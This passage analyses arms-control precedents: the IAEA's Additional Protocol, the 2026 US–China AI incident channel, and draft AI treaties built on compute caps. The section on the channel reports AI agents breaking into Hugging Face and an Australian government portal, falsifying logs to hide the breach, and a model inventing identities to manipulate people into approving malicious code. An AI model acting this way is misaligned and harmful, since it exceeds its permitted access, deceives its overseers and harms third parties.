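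Environmental sampling was the other important measure within the agency's existing legal powers, but in 1991 the technical groundwork for it had not been done. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium or plutonium that reveal what people have been doing nearby. Only intelligence services had the method until the IAEA used it in Iraq. The Board did not accept it for ordinary inspections until June 1995, after the agency's field trials in twelve countries and much argument about whether the results were reliable.

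| Measure | Legal basis | First formal proposal | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special inspections at undeclared places | Existing agreements | November 1991 | February 1992 |
| Designs of new plants before construction | Existing agreements, with revised arrangements | November 1991 | February 1992 |
| Reports on nuclear trade | Voluntary | January 1992 | Early 1993 |
| Environmental samples where inspectors already had access | Existing agreements | February 1995, after advice in 1993 | June 1995 |
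| Information on mines, manufacturing and research without nuclear material | New protocol | February 1995 | May 1997 |
| Access to places without declared nuclear material | New protocol | February 1995 | May 1997 |

### Measures that needed new law

The rest of the work began with a study. In April 1993 the agency's outside advisers recommended a long list of measures, and that November the secretariat set up Programme 93+2 to assess the cost, legality and technical value of each. The programme was named for its first year and the two years it was supposed to last. The advisers had suggested borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose access rules governments had just accepted, but India thought the convention was too new to copy and Mexico thought its legal framework did not apply.

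In February 1995 the agency set out a full package of measures. Governments would give it an "expanded declaration" covering their whole nuclear industry, and inspectors could visit declared sites and, in some cases, undeclared ones. The Board then spent time considering whether any of this required new law. It could have issued its own interpretation of the existing agreements, which the secretariat believed already let inspectors go anywhere on the site of a nuclear facility. But each agreement was a contract between the agency and one country, and the secretariat warned against reading more into it than was clearly there. According to Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), governments chose a single new instrument because it spared them a long and perhaps inconclusive dispute about which measures already had legal authority, and because it ensured that every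 country would accept the same terms.

In May the agency divided the package in two. Part 1 held the measures it could carry out under existing agreements, and Part 2 held the rest. The Board let the agency go ahead with Part 1 in June. The secretariat circulated a first draft of the protocol in November 1995, more than four years after the discoveries in Iraq. It revised the draft after discussion in March 1996 and put a formal text before the Board in June.

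By then the agency had given up a good deal. In 1995 it dropped its requests for information on military and industrial sites near nuclear plants and on research at universities. The November draft covered equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, as the United States badly wanted, but the June text left most of it out. Brazil's delegate had pointed out that one installation in his country bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, and asked whether inspectors would visit them all. The secretariat said it did not expect that they would.

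The Americans thought five years of discussion was enough and wanted the Board to approve the June text as it stood. After twelve hours of debate, the Board instead gave it to a committee open to all member states, which worked from July 1996 to April 1997. Countries with large nuclear industries wanted lower costs and less intrusion. Many also wanted the nuclear powers to accept some of the same rules, and all the nuclear powers eventually did so to some degree. Germany had resisted the whole effort at first. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a German researcher who says it took a telephone call from President Bill Clinton to Chancellor Helmut Kohl to change Germany's position.

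The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol at a special session in May 1997. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Approves '93+2' Protocol; Awaits Adoption by Member-States* called it the first major expansion of the agency's inspection powers in 25 years.

### Whether a text in 1991 would have helped

The Iraqi case appears to support the idea that preparation speeds agreement. There was no prepared text, and the agreement took about 70 months. The measures based on existing law came much sooner, as did the later disarmament of Syria. Rosenthal and colleagues also attribute the short formal negotiation of 1996 and 1997 to the five years of review before it. Others explain the ten days in Moscow in much the same way.

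But in this case all that groundwork came after the shock, and governments still used it. They were still interested in 1993, although Kingdon's account implies they should have lost interest by then. This was partly because of new events. North Korea's refusal made the subject urgent again, and in South Africa, which had given up six nuclear weapons, inspectors could try out wide access with a cooperative government. The agency's Board also met about five times a year and discussed the matter at almost every meeting. A permanent institution with a paid staff can keep working on a proposal long after press coverage fades. Having a draft ready when a crisis occurs therefore matters less for agreements that such a body can negotiate.

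A draft from 1990 would also have had serious gaps. Some of its contents were foreseeable, because the officials who wrote the 1971 model knew what they had left out. Environmental sampling was not foreseeable, at least for the agency. Nor was the value of monitoring the trade in centrifuge parts, which became clear only after inspectors saw what Iraq had bought. Preparation works best against a failure that people have already imagined, as in 1958, when seismologists knew they were looking for underground explosions.

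The delay came mainly from governments' objections, not from the missing text. The secretariat produced its early proposals within months of the discoveries, then spent a year or more cutting them down to what governments would accept. The objections hardly changed between 1992 and 1996 and concerned cost, trade secrets and the unfairness of rules that did not bind the nuclear powers. A full draft in the summer of 1991 would have faced the same objections immediately. It might have saved one or two of the six years, mainly by allowing the field trials and legal analysis to start earlier. There is also a small chance that it would have passed more quickly while governments were still shocked by Iraq.

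The protocol is also only a model, which each country may accept or decline. By March 2009, almost twelve years after its approval, 90 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had concluded one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 138 countries that had put it into effect by December 2021. Iran signed in 2003 and, without ratifying the protocol, applied it until 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021. It stopped both times when its relations with Western governments broke down.

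## The US–China AI incident channel of 2026

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Neither side promised to limit anything, so the agreement resembles the hotline of 1963 and the accident notification convention of 1986 more than an arms treaty. The two governments reached the agreement roughly ten weeks after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. By late November neither government had publicly explained how the channel would work.

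### Accidents without a confrontation

An AI agent is a program that carries out long tasks by itself, for example by writing code and visiting websites. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, they also tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), it emerged in August that a model made by Anthropic, a rival laboratory, had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

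Unlike the Cuban crisis, these incidents were not a confrontation between rival governments. The political alarm came mostly in September, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic then called for stricter regulation, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that this would require cooperation with China. President Donald Trump dismissed the fears as a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China an advantage, while Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to benefit the United States.

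### The wording of September

The official American text on AI is three sentences long. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces it from the White House fact sheet on Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit. The first sentence establishes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. The second schedules the next exchange "by November 2026". In the third, the two countries agree "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published almost the same three sentences a day later, but with "AI" instead of "SI" and the next exchange "in" rather than "by" November.

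The two governments did not fully agree even on what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording".

*China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the AI agreement alongside cooperation on drugs and the loan of two giant pandas. It also reports that the two countries' armed forces separately promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither government has said how that arrangement and the AI channel would work together if, for example, a military AI system malfunctioned.

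Only press reports describe how the two sides reached this wording. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. He kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion. China accepted within five days, whereas the Soviet government had taken 114 days to accept the hotline. This comparison makes the 2026 talks look faster than they were, because American officials had been exploring an emergency channel since May and Chinese officials had probably heard of it then. Counted from May, the Chinese answer took more than four months.

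### A speech, a summit and an interview

Bessent gave a little more detail on the plan on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to "serious" incidents, a word the September texts did not use. He expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before release, and he wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The remarks are a statement of official American policy that the US wrote alone.

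Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) takes from Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel or any session of the dialogue, although the September statements had scheduled a session for November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout also promised more cooperation on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own account.

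The day after the Shenzhen talks, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control in general, but no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz.

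Bessent's first description of the understanding covers any military decision, but in the same interview he also spoke only of "major" military actions. The difference is large, because armies already use AI to pick out objects in drone images and to assess threats. Another question, raised on Centrum.cz, is whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Until both governments answer, it is safer to treat the understanding as an American minister's report of a conversation than as an agreement.

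Trump and Xi are due to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit near Miami, which is scheduled for 14 and 15 December according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, mentions tariffs as an expected topic of that meeting, but not the channel.

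### Earlier talks and proposals

The two governments had some groundwork to draw on, although little of it was in writing. In November 2023 they decided to hold official talks on AI, and their officials held the first meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called it "constructive", according to Xu and Yang's *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (2024). Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, judged the results modest in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

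The delegations wanted different things from the meeting, much as the scientists' governments had in 1958. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese government seemed to see the talks mainly as another way to steady relations, like earlier talks on climate. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

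The official talks then lapsed. A participant in the transition to the Trump administration recalls telling the new team to pick up the dialogue and says the team was not "particularly interested". Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, but *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published on 3 September 2026, still dated the last official one to May 2024.

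The participant's recollection comes from *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report from the week of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The report also contains the best evidence that the earlier talks influenced the 2026 channel. Officials described quiet discussions about "reviving talks on an emergency channel" and said that the release of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, had alarmed both governments. If the officials were right, the idea of a channel came from the Biden years and the Trump administration took it up two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the summer incidents may have helped the effort along but did not start it.

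On 19 May, China's foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two presidents had agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). His statement does not mention a channel for incidents. The dialogue in the September texts is evidently the same one.

Other links are only plausible. The understanding that Bessent reported in November 2026 extends the 2024 nuclear statement to other military decisions, and the Chinese side may have found it easier to discuss because Xi had already accepted the narrower version. But Bessent did not present it as a continuation of Biden's work, and few American officials seem to have worked on both, since the Treasury rather than the National Security Council led the channel in 2026.

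The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Tsinghua University centre where Xiao works have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea. They argue that such forums last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Their advice to build channels before a crisis matches what the governments said they would do, but this is weak evidence of influence, because an alert line is an obvious proposal after an accident.

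None of this amounts to a draft. In that respect the groundwork for the channel looks much like that for the hotline.

### Which incidents, and who would report them

The table compares what the hotline negotiators had settled when they signed their memorandum with what the American and Chinese governments have announced.

| Question | Hotline, 20 June 1963 | AI incident channel, late November 2026 |
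|---|---|---|
| When to use it | In an "emergency", undefined | After an "incident", undefined; a "serious" one, according to Bessent |
| Who talks to whom | The two heads of government, through one terminal in each capital | Not announced |
| What to disclose | No rules | Not announced |
| Equipment, languages, codes and costs | Settled in the annex | Not announced |
| How a government learns of the event | Mostly through its own armed forces | No announced duty on companies to report |

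The governments have had little time. The hotline delegates signed 76 days after the Soviet government accepted the idea, and the same interval from 25 September 2026 ends on 10 December. The delegates also left "emergency" undefined, which did little harm because either leader could use the line whenever he wanted to talk. A definition matters more for an alert channel, which is supposed to get a government to report something it might prefer to hide.

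Experts who spoke to VOA disagree about where to set the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face, an American company, would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. The breach of the Australian portal might meet neither, because it happened in a third country.

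Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government reporting an accident would be admitting that something had gone wrong on its own side. After an attack, it would more likely use the channel to ask whether the other side was responsible, or to deny responsibility itself. Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Triolo expects technical staff to run the channel day to day, perhaps within existing AI safety institutes. An office doing both jobs would probably need clear rules on when to alert the country's leader.

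When the hotline was negotiated, Kennedy and Khrushchev commanded the forces whose accidents they feared, but the agents in the July 2026 incident belonged to a private company. Triolo says that both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to tell each other. Even a strict rule would not guarantee a fast warning, because a company may not immediately know that its agents are responsible. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published in August, says that the attack took place on 11–13 July and that the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That discovery took about a week, longer than the nearly three days Moscow took to disclose the Chernobyl accident.

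A useful warning would also have to reveal details that companies and governments like to keep secret, such as how the agents got out and what they were able to do. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect this information. The 1986 convention listed what to report after a nuclear accident, but there is no agreed list for AI.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders cannot supply these details by endorsing the idea. Agencies have to be able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up on decisions; otherwise the result is "a channel rather than a process". Officials could still save time by writing a reporting form, a severity scale and a contact list now, none of which would require either country to slow its AI development.

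### How much more was attainable

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says cooperation is difficult because the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still expects a dialogue to help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University likewise describes a conversation about risk as the "low-hanging fruit".

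Trump's statements support McGuire's view. On the morning of the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too, according to *Trump hosts Xi, eyes trade win*. Two days later he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* he puts the American lead at a year or more and adds, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." That attitude could limit the channel as well as any broader treaty, because an honest incident report reveals something about what a country's models can do.

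He sounded more flexible after Shenzhen. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He also mentioned "joint guardrails" but did not say what they were. On the same trip, however, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These remarks are too vague and contradictory to show that he has changed his position.

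McGuire's limit can also change. In early 2025 the Trump administration had no interest in talking to China about AI risks, but by May 2026 one new model had changed that. A worse accident than the one at Hugging Face could make both governments willing to do more, or make each blame the other. Bessent has already claimed that AI attacks come from Chinese models, although the agents at Hugging Face ran on American models.

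The channel has survived the rivalry so far, partly because the negotiators kept it separate from the rest of the relationship. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The presidents met anyway and, according to the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. A similar separation had helped the hotline, but the hotline had machines, codes and operators by the end of the summer of 1963.

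## Draft AI treaties and who has written them

The US–China incident channel limits nothing, but researchers have written treaties that would. They had no government's mandate, so their texts are outside drafts.

Many documents described as proposals for an AI treaty are not treaty texts. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". That October China published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which is a list of principles. Both may influence what governments want, but neither contains terms that an inspector could check. Governments have negotiated at least one full treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention of 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, excludes national defence, and does not limit how capable an AI system may be.

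### A cap on computation, 2023

Developers train an AI model by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips to adjust the billions of values that determine how it behaves. They count these calculations in floating-point operations, or FLOP. More computation has generally produced more capable models, so people who draft AI treaties have set their limits in FLOP, much as the test ban negotiators set theirs in seismic magnitude.

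In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) of the AI company Conjecture set out an early draft treaty with fourteen articles. Governments would ban building, possessing or using AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. They would regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP, for example by requiring outside audits. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP by later estimates, so governments would have had to withdraw it from use.

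Governments would also declare where they kept large concentrations of chips, test emergency plans for halting a training run, set up a hotline between leaders, and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. Miotti's draft is clear about what to ban but gives little idea of how to check compliance. He left the international agency that would enforce the treaty and the rules for admitting independent investigators to later negotiation. Test ban diplomats had spent more than three years in Geneva on much the same questions without settling them.

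### The MIRI agreement of 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, an AI much better than people at every mental task. In November 2025, four of its researchers published a draft agreement with fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement would stop developers from making general AI more capable until they knew how to do so safely, which might take decades. The report has more than fifty pages and includes notes on each article. A sixteen-page version with the same title (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

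The limits on training depend on the amount of computation.

| Computation | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved methods only |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology |

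By August 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's highest limit. One of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was then close to the state of the art. The draft would let people keep using these models but not retrain them heavily. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

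To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days after the agreement takes effect, each country would gather its larger groups of chips into declared facilities open to inspection. This rule would cover any group more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so the owner of an undeclared group could not easily train a banned model. Newly made chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

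Better training methods would let developers do more with the same computation, so the draft also bans some research on AI methods and chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish banned work. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think a limit on computation would not last without such restrictions. Checking compliance would depend partly on interviews with researchers, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 of them.

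### Two countries with a veto

The United States and China would form the agreement's Executive Council and decide by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. Other states could join the agreement and suggest amendments, but they could vote on amendments only if the United States and China let them onto the council.

The council must also approve every "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. The Soviet government had wanted a similar veto over test ban inspections. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, close to the number the Americans requested from the Soviet Union in 1960, but a government with a veto could refuse them all. To compensate, the draft gives both powers everything the technical body learns and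 forbids each to interfere with the other's intelligence gathering, which the draft defines to include cyber operations. It is hard to imagine either government allowing the other to hack its systems without trying to stop it.

Article XII would allow any party, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities if there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, including the facilities of a country outside the agreement. The other parties would promise not to treat this as aggression. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

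*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, If Anyone Builds It's online companion to a book on the same danger, shares most of these articles but distributes power differently. Its council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A simple majority could order a challenge inspection. A developer could start a mid-sized training run if the international agency did not respond within 30 days, whereas the MIRI draft requires written approval from both powers.

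The US and British governments also offered two versions in August 1962, one for each kind of test ban. The two AI texts could be useful in the same way, because governments would argue over whether two countries or fifteen should be in charge. The online version comes with a warning that its drafters are "not policymakers" and "not well-versed in international law".

### What the drafters borrowed

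Each article in the MIRI report comes with a discussion of precedents. The table gives the main ones.

| Subject | Older treaty | Change in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Parties must help, or at least not hinder, efforts to stop outsiders |
| Numerical limits | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922; Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Computation instead of warship tonnage or kilotons |
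| Declaring equipment and where it is | START, 1991 | Chips instead of missiles |
| Not obstructing the other side's intelligence gathering | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Names cyber and signals intelligence |
| Answering a complaint | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Five days instead of ten |
| Withdrawal | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Twelve months' notice instead of 90 days, with removal or destruction of the chips |

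The MIRI draft would let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Agreement" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention for this wording, but it goes back to the 1963 Moscow talks between Harriman and Gromyko. US officials worried then that leaving would be too easy, whereas the MIRI draft makes it very hard. During the notice period, the departing country would have to hand over its larger groups of chips and its chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable, and after leaving it could still be attacked under Article XII.

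The drafters point out that a precedent shows governments once accepted a mechanism, but does not show that it will work for AI. They call their numbers guesses and expect governments to divide the subject among several agreements. They acknowledge that their treaty would give up some benefits of AI and the American lead, might expose secrets to inspectors, and could help authoritarian governments. They also admit that a new way of building AI with far fewer chips could make the treaty ineffective.

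### Beside the draft of 27 August 1962

The table compares the MIRI draft with the partial test ban draft that the Moscow negotiators used.

| | Partial test ban draft, 1962 | MIRI draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | American officials, with the British | Four researchers at a private institute |
| Mandate | Cleared by the departments and discussed with the president | None |
| Length | Preamble and six articles | Preamble and fifteen articles, with annexes still to write |
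| Inspectors | None | Permanent, in every large computing centre |
| Left open | A formula for permitting some peaceful explosions | Details in at least seven places, including the precise definition of an AI chip |
| Entry into force | Covered | Not covered |
| Answer from the other side | Rejected within days, with reasons | No government has offered it to another |

The MIRI draft is longer than the 1962 draft mainly because it requires inspectors, which the 1962 draft avoided by leaving out underground tests. Nobody has yet found a partial ban on AI that is as easy to check from outside a country as the 1962 draft's partial ban on tests.

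The MIRI draft's lack of an article on entry into force is more surprising. Several of its deadlines run from the date it enters into force, but none of its fifteen articles specifies how many countries, or which ones, must ratify it first. That requirement can determine how soon, if ever, a treaty takes effect. The 1986 nuclear accident convention took effect quickly because it needed only three countries, whereas the comprehensive test ban is still not in force. Miotti did include an article on signature and ratification.

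Such an article would also have to address Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors. In 1963 the negotiators avoided a similar quarrel about recognition by letting countries sign in any of three capitals.

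The lack of an official answer matters more than these gaps, which a competent lawyer could fill in a few days. The Americans and British at least learned from the Soviet rejection of 1962 what was still in dispute. Scher and colleagues have to guess which articles China or the Pentagon would refuse.

### How a limit on computation wears out

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a treaty sets a limit of *C* on training computation, after *t* years a developer who stays within it can build a model that would have taken *C* × 3ᵗ when the treaty was written. To keep the same effect, negotiators would have to lower the limit to *C* / 3ᵗ. The table applies this to the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

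| Years since drafting | Capability allowed by the limit, in FLOP at year 0 methods | Limit needed for the original effect | Time 16 H100s need to match the original limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After one year, a permitted run could produce a model like DeepSeek-V3, which the limit originally excluded. After a little over four years, a developer could match the capability originally achievable at the limit with a run of 10²² FLOP, which the draft leaves unsupervised. Sixteen H100s, which no one has to declare, could complete such a run in about a week.

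Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

The draft's ban on research should slow this erosion, but only once the treaty is in force. On this estimate, the limit published in November 2025 was a third as strict a year later. Miotti had proposed the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023. To be as strict in 2025 as Miotti's limit was in 2023, the MIRI limit would have had to be about a ninth of that, leaving aside small differences in how the two drafts count operations.

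Delay weakens an AI treaty draft that sets a fixed limit on computation, but it could help a test ban draft. A kiloton was the same in 1963 as in 1958, and better seismographs made a ban easier to check as the years passed.

Drafters can include a procedure for changing the limit. Miotti relied on the yearly conference. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can lower a limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States or China could therefore reverse the change by withholding approval. A draft could instead lower the limit by two thirds every year unless both governments agreed to stop, so neither could block the reductions alone.

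### The developers' proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies published proposals that treaty drafters might use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offered principles for legislation. According to the news site Common Dreams, he wants developers to assess an advanced model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

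This is an outline of American law and contains no promises between countries. Amodei also rejects the MIRI draft's main purpose, since he considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But some of his measures would fit into a treaty. The MIRI draft also places auditors inside high-risk organisations, and American companies that had worked with auditors at home might object less to international ones. Industry's fear of inspectors contributed to the American rejection of the biological weapons protocol in 2001.

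In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose common standards for AI developers. They want evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and they want developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. They give no numbers, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they also don't specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

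They do suggest a unit of measurement. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its formula is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each of the *N* pieces that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces, so lower is better.

If a developer finds a way to train the same model with less computation, the model's perplexity stays the same, so a treaty limit on perplexity would not weaken in the way the table shows for computation. However, inspectors can estimate computation in advance but can measure perplexity only once there is a model to test. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, partly because they divide text into different pieces. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that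 comparison is a problem and adds that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

Pachocki called for shared measures in an essay of 22 November, A News reported. A common test on texts that no company has seen would be useful groundwork, and companies could start it without waiting for a treaty.

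Critics quoted by Common Dreams doubt that Amodei's plan would do enough. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said it would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators cannot judge models one by one, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked much of Amodei's essay but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

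The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is the closest thing in American politics to the MIRI draft. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that AI legislation has largely stalled but that this could change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January. A national law could settle disputes among American departments and companies that would otherwise delay a treaty, though it would not bind China.

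### Whether to draft now

Scher and colleagues wrote their text so that leaders would have something to negotiate from once they decided to act. They also argue that waiting makes the task harder, because chips spread to more places and smaller groups of chips become dangerous. Drafting has already exposed problems that a general call for a ban would hide. For example, their definition of AI may be broad enough to cover spellcheckers. It is better to find such problems now than during a crisis, and doing so took only a few people's work.

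The out-of-date limits are a manageable weakness, because governments could update a number in a day if they agreed on what it should achieve. The definitions, inspection procedures and lists of equipment will probably last longer, though chips change quickly too.

A harder objection is that the text comes from one camp. In the preamble, governments would declare themselves alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". Many officials do not believe this, and some might dismiss the articles on chips because of it. Scher and colleagues reply that governments could support a halt for other reasons, since it would also reduce dangers such as misuse and mass unemployment. The preamble is easy to replace, and the Moscow negotiators largely rewrote the Western one. Removing the ban on research or the right to bomb a data centre would be much harder, because the drafters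 regard both as essential to making the agreement work.

More drafts would help, including some for people who want a less ambitious treaty. For example, a short agreement to declare large groups of chips would be useful both to governments that fear cyberattacks and to those that fear extinction. Chinese co-authors would help even more, since they could point out which clauses Beijing would refuse.

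The most serious objection is that governments lack political will rather than a draft text. The draft of the biological weapons protocol was complete in 2001, and the anthrax letters did not revive it. Scher and colleagues agree that the will does not yet exist. MIRI replies in its *Summary* that the will for a policy is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or near miss could change that.

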